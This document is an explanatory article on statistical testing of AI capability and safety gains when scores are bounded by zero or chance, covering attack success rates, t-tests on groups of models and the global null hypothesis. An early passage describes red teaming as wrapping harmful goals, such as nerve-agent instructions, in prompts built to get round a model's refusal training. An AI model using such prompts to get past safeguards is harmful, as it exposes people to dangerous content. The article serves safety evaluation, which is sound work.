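# Testing capability and safety gains when scores are bounded by chance or by zero

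## What is being tested, and why a floor matters

Developers and outside evaluators compare AI models by scoring each one on a set of test items. On a capability test, or benchmark, they count right answers. On a safety test, they count failures, such as harmful requests the model complied with. When a new model gives more right answers than an old one, or fails less often, its developer reports a gain.

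Many of these scores have a floor. A model cannot fail on fewer than zero requests, and a model that guesses on a four-option quiz will still get about a quarter of the questions right. Floors cause trouble mostly when someone tests a group of models together, because if no model's true score can be below the floor, the group's average true score can equal the floor only if every model's does.

### The scores

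Safety researchers often test a model by attacking it, which they call red teaming. They take a list of harmful goals, such as getting instructions for a nerve agent, and wrap each one in a prompt meant to get round the model's training to refuse. A judge then decides whether the reply counts as harmful. The judge can be a person, a simple rule such as a search for certain phrases, or another AI model. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of goals for which the attack draws a harmful reply, under a stated number of attempts and a stated judge. If testers try each of 200 goals up to five times, and the judge finds at least one harmful reply for 12 of them, the ASR is 12/200, or 6%. With a single attempt per goal the same model might score 2%, so the figure means little without the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026)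 defines ASR more loosely, as the fraction of attacks that the judge counts as successful, and treats the way single attacks are combined into a rate per goal as something the tester has to specify.

The refusal failure rate is the share of requests a model should refuse that it answers anyway, measured without an attack. If testers put 300 such requests to a model in plain words and it answers 9 of them, the rate is 3%. Like the ASR, it has a floor of zero.

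For accuracy, the floor that matters is usually the chance level, which is the accuracy that guessing would produce. It is 25% on questions with four options and 50% on questions with two. The baseline is the value a tester compares a score with, which may be zero, the chance level, or the rate of an earlier or rival model.

### True rates and observed rates

A model that answers 65 of 200 questions correctly has an observed accuracy of 32.5%. If the testers had written a different 200 questions of the same kind, it might have got 58 or 71 right. Its true rate, which can't be observed directly, is the probability that it succeeds on an item from the whole set the testers had in mind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) formalizes this by treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions, whose average score is the quantity of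 interest.

Near a floor, observed rates can differ misleadingly from true rates. A model that only guesses on 200 four-option questions has a true accuracy of exactly 25%, but its observed accuracy will be below 25% nearly half the time. If an attack has a true success rate of 1%, about 60% of tests on 50 goals will show no successes, so an observed rate of zero doesn't establish that the true rate is zero.

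Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a new attack succeeds against a model 65% of the time and an older attack 40%. Saying that the new attack had the higher success rate in the test is a descriptive claim, which nobody will dispute. Saying that it would also succeed more often on goals outside the test is an inferential claim, which needs statistics. Calling it "superior" is an evaluative claim, which needs both statistics and an argument that these rates capture what "superior" ought to mean. They may not if, for instance, the judge miscounts successes.

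*New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two things that a benchmark score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because an estimate of generalized accuracy also has to account for chance in which questions were included. Evaluators often report one percentage without specifying which of the two they mean.

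### Null hypotheses, p-values and intervals

The model that got 65 of 200 four-option questions right may know something, or it may have guessed well. To test this, the tester assumes a null hypothesis that the model's true accuracy is 25%, then calculates how likely a score at least this high would be under that assumption. A guessing model would get 50 right on average, and would get 65 or more right in about 1% of such tests. That 1% is the p-value. Testers commonly set a cut-off in advance, usually 0.05, and "reject" the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it.

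The calculation counted only results of 65 or more, which makes it a one-sided test. This suits someone who only wants to know whether the model beats guessing. A two-sided test would also count equally surprising low scores, which would roughly double the p-value here. A tester can also replace the hypothesis of "no effect" with another, such as a gain of 2 points or less, and ask whether the data rule it out.

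Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define the p-value more strictly, as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if *every* assumption behind the calculation holds. The null hypothesis is only one of those assumptions. In AI testing, for example, if some of the 200 questions had leaked into the model's training data, the p-value could be tiny even though the model would do no better than guessing on new questions.

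A p-value is calculated by assuming that the model was guessing, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean there is a 1% chance that it was. A large p-value also does not show that nothing happened. A safety team that finds "no significant increase" in refusal failures may have run too small a test to detect one. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that these mistakes persist even among people with advanced statistical training.

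A confidence interval is often more informative. Greenland and colleagues explain that if the test is repeated with different null values, the 95% interval contains those for which the p-value stays above 0.05. For a right-or-wrong score $\bar{s}$ on $n$ independent questions, Miller gives the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) as $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$ and the 95% interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 65 out of 200 correct, the standard error is 3.3 points and the interval runs from 26% to 39%. The model probably beats guessing, but the data fit a trivial margin about as well as a respectable one. The "95%" is the share of such intervals that will contain the true value over many valid uses of the method, not the probability that this particular interval does.

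For a group of models, the standard tool is the one-sample t-test, which compares the average of several numbers with a fixed baseline and uses their spread to estimate how far off that average might be. Suppose a laboratory applies a new training method to six models, and their accuracy changes by −1, 0, +1, +4, +8 and +18 percentage points. The average change is +5 and the standard deviation is 7.2, so the standard error of the average is $7.2/\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.9. Dividing 5 by 2.9 gives a t-value of 1.7, which for six models corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.07. The test does not reject the hypothesis that the average change is zero.

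### These models, or models in general

That result may look too cautious. If the laboratory used 1,000 questions before the new training and another 1,000 after it, and the models got about half of them right, the random choice of questions gives each model's change a standard error of about 2.2 points. The standard error of the average change over the six models is only 0.9 points. An average gain of 5 points is therefore more than five standard errors from zero, with a p-value far below one in a million.

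Both calculations are correct, but they test different claims. The tiny p-value comes from a fixed-effects analysis, which takes the six models as given and allows only for noise in measuring them. It supports the claim that *these six models* improved on average. The t-test is a random-effects analysis. It treats the six as a sample from the wider population of models to which someone wants to apply the claim, and tests whether the average improvement in that population is above zero.

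Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, set out the arithmetic for brain scans, where the members of the group are people. Each person $k$ has a true effect, and the true effects vary around a population average $\Delta\mu$ with variance $\sigma_2^2$. The scanner adds measurement noise with variance $\sigma_1^2$. The estimates that reach the researcher therefore follow

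$$\widehat{\Delta\beta}_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\Delta\mu,\ \sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2).$$

A fixed-effects analysis leaves out $\sigma_2^2$. In the example of the six models, question noise accounts for about 2.2 points of spread and the observed spread is 7.2, so nearly all of it comes from real differences in how the models respond to the training. Asking each model another 10,000 questions would shrink $\sigma_1^2$ but barely change the t-test, so improving the test would require more models.

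Random-effects inference requires evaluators to say what the population is and why the tested models represent it. Evaluators rarely draw models at random. They test the ones they can get, and several of those may share a developer and much of their training data. Six such models provide less information than six unrelated ones.

The classic warning against presenting one kind of inference as the other comes from psychology, where Herbert Clark named the mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. Suppose people handle nouns and verbs equally well at a task such as spelling. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of people, and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds the opposite,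 also significantly. Both calculated correctly, but they reported results about particular lists of words as facts about the English language. Testing more people on the same words would make both experimenters more confident without correcting the mistake.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only among people, or only among words, gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which turns a nominal 5% rate into 50% or more.

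Ball and colleagues applied the point to claims about GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. They gave it ten-item lists of the words "mango" and "peach" and asked how often "mango" appeared. GPT-4 was right in 445 of 500 trials (89.0%) when the question came before the list, and in 483 of 500 (96.6%) when the list came first. The usual margin of error around 89.0% is 2.7 points either way, so sampling luck does not explain the gap. On twenty-item lists, it scored 48.2% with the question first and 76.2% with the list first. Replacing the fruit with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered the question-first score to 29.6%. The usual margin of error covers only the luck of which lists came up. Where the choice of wording also matters, Ball and colleagues point out, that margin is a lower bound on the real uncertainty, and it falls short by an unknown amount.

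In an AI comparison, the fallacy can therefore arise over the questions, the prompt wording, and the models. A study that tests four models on 5,000 questions has a large sample for claims about questions but a sample of only four for claims about models.

### Four claims that a "gain" can make

Even with the population settled, "the new training reduces refusal failures" can mean at least four different things. Each claim needs its own test, because a test can only provide evidence against the hypothesis it was designed to reject.

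| Claim | What it would mean here | Hypothesis the test must reject |
|---|---|---|
| Some model shows the gain | At least one model in the population fails less often after the training | No model fails less often |
| Most models show it | More than half of them fail less often | Half of them or fewer do |
| The gain has a given size | The average fall is at least 2 points | The average fall is less than 2 points |
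| One group shows more of it than another | Developer A's models improve more than developer B's | A's models improve no more than B's |

One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. If one model in ten improves by 20 points and the other nine do not change, the average fall is 2 points and at least one model has improved, but most have not. If all ten improve by a tenth of a point, most models have improved, but the gain is too small to matter much.

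A real example of the same confusion involves GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues made in 2024 by changing details such as names and numbers in an older benchmark, GSM8K. They reported that language models did worse on the altered problems. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* reanalyzes their results for 25 models. Tested one at a time at the 5% level, three models did significantly worse on the altered problems, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. These results don't show that the drop was limited to three models, because the GSM8K scores rested on only 100 questions per model. At an accuracy of 80%, that leaves a margin of error of about 8 points either way, enough to hide a real drop in many of the 21.

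The reanalysis then tested models jointly. A base model and its fine-tuned version are not independent, nor are two sizes of one design, so it reduced the 25 models to seven by keeping the largest recent model of each family. A paired test on those seven gave a one-sided p-value of 0.023. Using the smallest models instead gave 0.039. These results are some evidence, though not strong, of a general tendency to do worse. They do not establish how many models do worse or by how many points, which would require a different analysis of the same scores.

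A claim that one group of models improved more than another requires a test of the difference between their improvements. Suppose refusal failures fall by 4 points among developer A's models and by 2 points among developer B's, each with a standard error of 1.5. A's fall is significant (one-sided p about 0.004) and B's is not (about 0.09), but the difference between the falls is 2 points with a standard error of $\sqrt{1.5^2+1.5^2}$, or about 2.1, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.17. These results therefore don't establish that the training works for A and fails for B.

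## Know what a test of the group average can show

When six models' accuracy changed by anything from −1 to +18 points, a t-test could check whether the average change in the wider population was above zero. That worked because training can make a model worse as well as better. But an attack success rate (ASR) can't go below zero, so a t-test of the average ASR against zero tests the much weaker claim that the attack has some chance of working on at least one model. Someone who reads that "the average ASR across 20 models was significantly above zero" will probably conclude that the attack works on models in general, which the test doesn't show even if every number is right.

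Allefeld and colleagues made this argument about brain imaging. In a typical experiment they criticize, people look at two kinds of picture in a scanner. The researchers train a classifier, a program that learns to sort recordings into categories, on part of each person's recordings and test it on the rest. If a patch of brain carries no information about which kind of picture the person saw, the classifier can only guess, and will be right 50% of the time. The researchers run a one-sided t-test of the accuracies, one per person, against 50%. If the result is significant, they conclude that the information is typically present in people's brains.

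Researchers still do this. For example, *ERP Decoding Analysis of Visual Working Memory Processes in Schizophrenia* used one-sample t-tests to compare decoding accuracy with chance, and concluded that brain signals in the patient group distinguished between stimulus categories.

### Why a floor changes the hypothesis

Suppose first that researchers measure something with a direction, such as how much more strongly a patch of brain responds to faces than to houses. The difference will be positive in some people and negative in others. The null hypothesis that the average difference is zero describes a possible population, in which the patch responds more to faces in half the people and more to houses in the other half, and the differences cancel out. The random-effects model assumes that true differences follow a normal distribution, where the average is also the median. If the test rejects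 the null hypothesis in favour of a positive average, then the patch responds more to faces in more than half the population, which is a reasonable meaning of "typical".

To use the same test on accuracies, the researchers have to assume the same kind of model:

$$a_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\bar{a},\ \varsigma_2^2), \qquad \hat{a}_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\bar{a},\ \varsigma_1^2+\varsigma_2^2).$$

Here $a_k$ is person $k$'s true accuracy, $\hat{a}_k$ is the observed accuracy, $\varsigma_2^2$ is the variation between people and $\varsigma_1^2$ is the measurement noise. The null hypothesis is that the population average $\bar{a}$ equals the chance level $a_0$ of 50%.

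But true accuracy can't be below chance. A classifier can use a weaker response to faces just as well as a stronger one, so any usable information in the recordings puts the true accuracy above chance. If there is none, the true accuracy is at chance. Observed accuracies do fall below 50%, but Allefeld and colleagues attribute this to bad luck in a finite test, and that variation belongs in $\varsigma_1^2$, not $\varsigma_2^2$.

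Under the null hypothesis, the model's normal distribution of true accuracies is centred on 50%. If its variance $\varsigma_2^2$ were above zero, half the population would have true accuracies below 50%, which is impossible. The variance must therefore be zero, so everyone's true accuracy is exactly 50%.

This holds for any distribution, not just a normal one. The population average exceeds the chance level by the average of the individual excesses, $a_k - a_0$. None of these can be negative, so they can average zero only if every one is zero.

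"The average is at chance" has therefore turned into "every single person is at chance":

$$H_0:\ a_k = a_0 \ \text{ for every } k.$$

This is the global null hypothesis, a term that Allefeld and colleagues take from Nichols and colleagues (2005). Under it, nobody has the effect, so a significant result supports only the claim that somebody does, meaning that $a_k > a_0$ for at least one $k$. Although the researchers have nominally carried out a random-effects analysis, they have learned no more about the population than they would have from a fixed-effects analysis.

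*Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince, Paton and colleagues, 2021) accepts this conclusion for experiments in which all effects are positive. It also illustrates how much the two null hypotheses differ when effects can go either way. In its simulation, 50 people had true effects that varied around a population average of zero, and each person completed 500 trials. Tested individually, 32 of the 50 showed a significant effect. If nobody had an effect, the probability of that many would be less than $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$, so the global null hypothesis is false. The t-test on the 50 averages correctly did not reject its own null hypothesis, because the population average was zero. When effects cannot fall below zero, any true effect in anyone raises the population average above zero, so the two null hypotheses are either both true or both false.

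The floor also affects the calculation of the p-value. The usual derivation of a test statistic's distribution assumes that there are possible values on every side of the null value. Allefeld and colleagues note that this derivation fails here because the null value lies at the edge of the possible range.

A $t$-test of the global null hypothesis makes little sense when an ASR is tested against zero. If every model's true ASR is zero, no attack ever succeeds, so every observed rate is zero and $t$ is zero divided by zero. A single harmful reply, if the judge classified it correctly, proves the hypothesis false without a statistical test.

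### What the simulations showed

The argument is about true accuracies, but observed accuracies can fall on either side of chance. Allefeld and colleagues therefore used simulations to check whether the t-test behaves normally in practice.

They simulated groups of 17 people, each with 300 trials split evenly between two conditions. They drew each person's true difference in brain activation between the conditions from a normal distribution with a chosen average and spread. A classifier tried to tell the conditions apart, and they compared the 17 accuracies with 50% using a one-sided t-test with a cut-off of 0.05. They repeated the test five million times at each of many settings and recorded how often it rejected the null hypothesis.

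Researchers normally use a simulation like this to check whether a test keeps its false positive rate to 5% or less when the null hypothesis is true. Allefeld and colleagues instead looked for the settings at which the test rejected no more than 5% of the time, and took those settings to be the null hypothesis it was actually testing.

Strictly, there were none, since the lowest rejection rate was 5.5%. The authors think this is because the accuracies are only roughly normal, and they consider the excess small enough to ignore. As the argument predicted, the lowest rate occurred under the global null hypothesis, where the average activation difference and the spread between people were both zero, so nobody had an effect.

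Away from that point, more variation between people made the t-test on accuracies *more* likely to give a significant result. With an ordinary two-sided t-test on the activation differences themselves, more variation made significance harder to reach, as it should. Accuracy ignores the direction of each person's response, so people who respond in opposite ways all raise the average accuracy. Inconsistency between people therefore counts as evidence for an effect that researchers will then call typical. The problem got worse when the classifier used 2 or 10 brain locations instead of one.

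In these simulations, activation differences followed a normal distribution. If such a distribution has any spread at all, practically nobody has a difference of exactly zero, so either no one in the population has an effect or everyone does. Another version of the simulations therefore gave a chosen proportion of the population an effect of fixed size and everyone else none. The rejection rate fell to the 5% level only when that proportion was zero. When the effect was strong enough, the test was very likely to be significant even if only a small minority had it.

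This version fits AI models better. An attack could plausibly work on a few models and fail completely on the rest, but it isn't obvious what it would mean for models to "respond in opposite directions" when the measure is an attack success rate.

Allefeld and colleagues also compared tests on real data from 12 people who had looked at objects from four categories while in a scanner. The t-test against chance was significant in about 14% of the voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain. The researchers then tested the global null hypothesis directly, using the lowest of the 12 accuracies at each voxel. If a guessing classifier has probability $p$ of scoring at least that well for one person, it has probability $p^{12}$ of doing so for all 12. Even an unremarkable lowest score can therefore be strong evidence, because when $p$ is 0.5, $p^{12}$ is about 0.0002. This minimum-statistic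 test was significant in about 27% of voxels, with both tests corrected for the number of voxels.

So the t-test tested the same hypothesis as the minimum statistic and detected less. This is only one dataset, though, and the minimum statistic does well when an effect is present in nearly everyone. If an attack works on three models out of 20, the lowest ASR is zero. A completely safe model would also score zero every time, so the minimum statistic could not detect the effect.

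### Three affected models are enough

Allefeld and colleagues wrote about brain imaging in people. The extension to AI models, including the calculation that follows, comes from neither their paper nor the literature on AI evaluation.

AI researchers use t-tests on groups of models, often on scores for which the problem does not arise. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) tested ten models in six languages and compared their accuracy in the language of their country of origin (77.33% on average) with their accuracy in the others (64.95%). The difference was not significant (p = 0.108), and the paper warns that the samples were small and not independent. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested whether ten language models judged speakers of various dialects differently from speakers of standard American English. In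 both studies the difference could have been positive or negative, so the t-test can be interpreted in the usual way. The problem arises when the baseline is the lowest possible score, as when an ASR is tested against zero.

Suppose that a laboratory runs an attack against $N$ models, that $k$ of them show the same observed rate $r$, and that the rest show zero. The average rate is $kr/N$. The sample standard deviation works out at

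$$s = r\sqrt{\frac{k(N-k)}{N(N-1)}}.$$

To get $t$, divide the average by its standard error, $s/\sqrt{N}$. The rate $r$ appears in both and cancels, which leaves

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{k(N-1)}{N-k}}.$$

For example, a laboratory might test an attack on 20 models with 200 harmful goals. The attack fails on every goal against 17 of the models and succeeds on 12 goals, or 6%, against each of the other three. The average ASR is 0.9% and its standard error is 0.49 points, so $t$ is 1.83. The one-sided p-value is 0.041, and the laboratory can report that the average ASR is significantly above zero. If the attack had succeeded on 60% of goals against those three models, the average would have been 9% and the standard error 4.9 points, but $t$ would still have been 1.83.

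The table gives $t$ for other numbers of affected models, with the value needed for one-sided significance at 5% in the last row.

| Affected models | Out of 10 | Out of 20 | Out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 1.83 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 2.45 | 2.18 | 2.08 |
| Needed | 1.83 | 1.73 | 1.68 |

Three affected models are enough for a significant average in every column, although they make up 30% of the group in the first and 7.5% in the last. Testing more models doesn't change this. As the group grows, $t$ for three affected models falls towards $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, but the value needed for significance falls towards 1.64, so three affected models out of 1,000 would still give a significant result. A stricter test only raises the number of affected models needed. It is four for a two-sided test at 5% in groups of these sizes, and six for a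 one-sided test at 1% in groups of 20 or 40.

This limits what the test can show about models in general. If an attack works on one model in ten, with the same observed rate on each, a random sample of 20 models will include at least three affected ones about 32% of the time, a sample of 40 about 78% of the time, and a sample of 100 almost always. A laboratory that tests enough models is therefore nearly certain to find a "significant average ASR" for an attack that does nothing to 90% of models.

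If only one model is affected, $t$ is exactly 1, however many models there are and however badly that one fails. *Evidence against the Detectability of a Hippocampal Place Code* (Nolan, Vromen and colleagues, 2018) adopts the argument for a study of how the brain represents location, and explains it by saying that the average rises above chance as soon as one person has an effect. That is true of the average, but one affected person or model will not make the t-test significant.

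Real rates are rarely equal. If the observed rates are $r_1, r_2, \dots$, the same formula holds when $k$ is replaced by

$$k' = \frac{(\sum r_i)^2}{\sum r_i^2}.$$

This equals $k$ when all the affected models have the same rate, and is smaller when their rates differ. If the three models had rates of 2%, 6% and 10%, $k'$ would be 2.3, $t$ would be 1.58, and the result would no longer be significant.

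As a result, finding a very dangerous model can make the average ASR "not significant". In the earlier example, three of the 20 models have an ASR of 6% and the other 17 are safe. If one of those 17 turns out to have an ASR of 60%, the group is clearly more dangerous, but $k'$ drops from 3 to 1.6, $t$ drops from 1.83 to 1.30, and the p-value rises from 0.04 to 0.10. This happens because the one extreme score multiplies the standard error by about six and the average by only about four.

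With a chance-level baseline, the formula is only approximate, because the scores of models that guess will scatter around 25%. The scatter hardly matters on a long test. If 20 models each answer 1,000 four-option questions, and 16 of them guess while four have a true accuracy of 45%, the formula gives a $t$ of 2.18. Allowing for noise in each model's score lowers the typical value to about 2.15, with a p-value of about 0.02. The average accuracy of 29% is then significantly above chance, even though 16 of the 20 models are guessing.

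### Objections to the argument

Allefeld and colleagues accept that the t-test does what it was designed to do. In all the cases they examined, it tested whether the population average was above the floor, and when the result was significant, the average generally was above it. They object to inferring from a raised average that the effect is typical. That inference works for a normal distribution but fails for a score with a floor.

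The average does matter to some people. For example, a company that spreads its customers evenly over 20 models needs to know the average ASR under a given attack. A test against zero does not estimate that average, and the usual confidence interval is not much use so close to zero. In the example with three models at 6%, the 95% t-interval for the average ASR runs from −0.1% to 1.9%, which includes impossible negative rates.

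A better objection is that the global null hypothesis may be the one a tester wants to reject. Allefeld and colleagues accept this too, and leave the choice of hypothesis to the researcher. Ince and colleagues point out that the global null hypothesis is still a hypothesis about a population, although they call it "quite a blunt tool". In safety testing, a blunt tool may be good enough. If a developer claims that none of its models will help someone make a nerve agent, the claim is false if one model does, even if the other 19 refuse.

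However, the t-test is unsuitable for that aim. If every attack succeeds against one model out of 20 and none succeeds against the others, $t$ is 1 and the p-value is about 0.17, so the test fails to reject the obviously false hypothesis that no model is vulnerable. It would be better to examine each model separately, or to combine the models' individual p-values by an established method such as Fisher's, which Allefeld and colleagues list among the procedures that explicitly test the global null hypothesis.

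Other researchers have objected to the t-test because accuracies don't follow the distribution it assumes. *Statistical inference and multiple testing correction in classification-based multi-voxel pattern analysis (MVPA)* (Stelzer, Chen and Turner, 2013) proposed a replacement that doesn't need that assumption. The method shuffles the category labels within each person's data, so there is nothing left to decode, and reruns the classifier to see what accuracies come out by luck. It then draws one shuffled result per person, averages them, and repeats this many times to see how high a group average can get by luck alone. Because accuracies are often neither normally distributed nor symmetric around chance, *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness* (Barnett, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) used this method on scans of 29 people, with 25 shuffles per person and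 10,000 group averages.

This is an improvement, because the p-values don't depend on a wrong distribution. But each of those shuffled averages comes from a group in which *nobody's* data contain any information. A result that stands out from them is therefore evidence that at least one person's data do, which is the same conclusion the t-test supported.

Another common replacement repeatedly flips randomly chosen people's scores around the baseline and counts how often the average comes out at least as high as the one observed. This assumes that, if the null hypothesis holds, a person who scored 58% could as easily have scored 42%. *Sensorimotor Representation of Speech Perception* explicitly assumes that accuracies are symmetric around chance under the null hypothesis.

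For an ASR tested against zero, flipping the sign would turn 6% into −6%, a rate no model can have, but the p-value can still be calculated. If $k$ models have rates above zero, the average is as high as the observed one only when all $k$ keep their positive sign, so the p-value is $1/2^k$. This is 0.125 with three affected models and 0.031 with five, regardless of how high their rates are or how many other models are safe. The t-test gives a significant result with three equally bad models, and the flipping test does so with five, even if 1,000 models were tested.

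Brodersen and colleagues (2013) proposed a more ambitious fix, a statistical model of the accuracies that allows for different amounts of noise in different people and uses more realistic distributions. Allefeld and colleagues credit it with both improvements, but object that it still allows true accuracies below chance and is therefore a better version of the same t-test. They add that even a perfect model of the population would not solve the problem while the test is about the average, because a small affected minority is enough to raise the average. They argue for testing the proportion of people who have the effect, and suggest calling an effect typical when more than half the population has it.

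Kajimura, Hoshino and Murayama (2023), in *Stimulus-specific random effects inflate false-positive classification accuracy in multivariate-voxel-pattern-analysis*, also improve the test of the average. They address the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in brain imaging, where everyone in an experiment usually sees the same pictures. If the sun happens to appear in more of the beach pictures than the mountain pictures, a classifier may pick up on the sun in everyone's data. In a t-test, this chance difference between the pictures looks like agreement between people, so the false-positive rate climbs towards 100% as more people take part. Kajimura and colleagues fix this with a mixed-effects model, which allows for variation between both people and pictures.

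One of the two null models in their simulations gives each person a random tendency, centred on zero, to do better or worse than chance, so about half of the simulated people have a true accuracy below 50%. In such a population, an average at chance would not mean that everyone was at chance, and the t-test's null hypothesis would keep its ordinary meaning. This model is realistic only if a true score can fall below the baseline.

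## Check whether the true score can fall below the baseline

When the average score is at the baseline, we can conclude that every model is at the baseline only if no model's true score can be lower. This requires a strict bound, meaning a limit on the true score and not just the observed one. The ASR and the refusal failure rate have a strict bound at zero, but accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark has no strict bound at chance, because a model can be reliably wrong.

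Evaluators have to work out whether a bound is strict from how they define the score and collect the data. Low test scores don't settle this, since a model that only guesses will often score below chance.

### Scores with a strict bound

Apart from failure rates, some scores have a floor because they ignore direction. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another, such as how much a model's answers reveal about whether the user claimed to be a doctor. It is zero if the answers are unrelated to the claim and positive if they are related in any way, whether users who claim to be doctors get franker or vaguer answers. Allefeld and colleagues call measures that rise and fall with mutual information "information-like", and argue that they all have a floor too. A classifier's weights are not information-like, because they can be negative.

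An absolute difference also ignores direction, and noise alone makes its average greater than zero. Suppose a laboratory compresses ten models, and the compression has no effect on their accuracy. The laboratory tests each model on 1,000 questions before compression and another 1,000 after, and the models get about half of them right. The choice of questions alone gives each observed change a standard error of 2.2 points. The signed changes will average close to zero, but their absolute values will average about 1.8 points, and a t-test of those values against zero will typically give a $t$ of about 4. The laboratory would report a highly significant change in accuracy even though there was none. Mutual information has the same defect when researchers calculate it directly from observed frequencies, because noise can only push it up from zero.

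Dropping the signs also stops known biases from cancelling, a problem that Allefeld and colleagues credit Todd and colleagues (2013) with identifying. If five of the ten models get the harder questions before compression and the other five get them after, the difference in difficulty cancels out in the average signed change but not in the average absolute change, so it is safer to keep the signs.

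Accuracy can also have a strict bound when researchers use it to measure information. For example, a probe is a classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It might learn to tell whether the model is reading a true or a false statement. In cross-validation, researchers train the probe on part of the data, test it on the rest, and rotate the parts. As with brain scans, the classifier can learn a pattern in either direction, whether higher activations go with true statements or with false ones, so its true accuracy should not fall below 50%.

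That conclusion depends on defining "true accuracy" as Allefeld and colleagues do, as the average over endless repetitions of the whole experiment, including the training. A single probe trained on unlucky examples could learn a weak pattern backwards, and its true accuracy on new data would then be below 50%. Someone who trains one probe, freezes it and tests it therefore cannot assume that its true accuracy is at least 50%.

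### Below-chance results from a classifier

Researchers who use such classifiers often see below-chance accuracies. Bad luck in a finite test explains many of these, but some are too low for luck to plausibly explain. Cross-validation assumes that the different parts of the data come from the same distribution, and Allefeld and colleagues think a violation of this assumption is the most likely cause of these very low accuracies. The accuracy then no longer meaningfully measures information, and the researchers need to fix the data or the design.

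A probe could score below chance if most of the true statements in the first batch of prompts were long and most of those in the second batch were short. A probe that picked up on length in the first batch would be wrong about most of the second. An accuracy of 30% would then reflect the reversed link between length and truth, since activations can't hold less than no information.

Cross-validation can produce an accuracy of 0% even when a probe has learned nothing about truth. For example, with 50 true and 50 false statements, each statement can be tested using a probe trained on the other 99. When the test statement is true, the training set has 49 true and 50 false statements, so a probe that has learned only which label is more common will answer "false". It will likewise answer "true" for every false statement, and so get all 100 wrong.

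Another objection is that someone could build a classifier to give the wrong answer every time. Allefeld and colleagues agree, but reply that its accuracy would no longer measure the information in the data. If a programmer swaps the outputs of a classifier that is right 80% of the time, its accuracy drops to 20%, but the data are just as informative. The information would then correspond to $-(a-a_0)$, the distance below chance, instead of $a-a_0$. Their argument applies only when accuracy is used to measure information.

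They also exempt experiments that train a classifier on one contrast and test it on another. For example, researchers might train a probe on plain statements and test it on negated ones. If the probe learned to recognize something that negation reverses, its true accuracy could be well below 50%.

Changing the baseline can also remove the bound. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, trained probes on the activations of models reading pairs of code functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. On pairs matched for length, a probe rated the flawed version as more suspicious 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a classifier that used only weighted counts of the words and symbols in the code. A probe can score below 64%, so "no better than word counts" is an ordinary null hypothesis.

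### Language models can do worse than guessing

Benchmark accuracy measures whether a model answers correctly, not whether it contains information that someone could use to find the correct answers. A model that reliably picks the wrong option therefore scores below chance.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, gave language models pairs of sentences that differed in one word. In one kind of pair, the cure for a disease was discovered either "by the guest", which is odd but possible, or "by the medication", which is impossible. A model was right if it assigned the possible sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. On the 154 English pairs of this kind, all 40 models listed scored between 16.8% and 42.6%. The models seem to have favoured words related to the rest of the sentence, as "medication" is to "disease".

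Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, scored lowest. Random guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a trillion tests. The model scored 100% when choosing between "doctor" and "stamp". The highest score, 42.6%, is weaker evidence, since guessing would produce a score that low about 4% of the time. All the models were also tested on the same sentences, so their 40 low scores are not independent evidence. On a similar test with 57 Mandarin pairs, scores ranged from 22.4% to exactly 50%.

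These were fairly small models without any training as chatbots, but more training did not fix the problem. Michaelov and colleagues also tested Pythia, a set of models available at many stages of training. On the pairs like "guest" and "medication", the model with 1.4 billion parameters fell from 45.8% before training to 25.2% at the end, which is below chance. On the pairs like "doctor" and "stamp", it rose from 41.9% to 100%.

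A model that favors one answer can also score below chance on some of the items. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether sentences were grammatical. One model, text-davinci-003, answered "yes" 89.1% of the time. The 95% interval for its accuracy was 95% to 99% on grammatical sentences and 8% to 19% on ungrammatical ones. Half of the sentences were grammatical, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored 50% overall, and text-davinci-003 scored 55.6%. On a test with only the ungrammatical sentences, it would have scored far below chance.

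There is also some evidence that current models can score below chance. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three exam answers to their authors, who were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer. DeepSeek V4 matched it correctly in 4 of 42 trials. Guessing would average 14 correct matches and would get 4 or fewer about once in 3,000 tests. But all 42 trials used the same text, which Lee had chosen because it ran against a stereotype, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do on other texts. Over all three answers, the model averaged 0.69 correct matches per trial, against 1 for guessing (p = 0.045). Lee calls this "suggestive rather than established".

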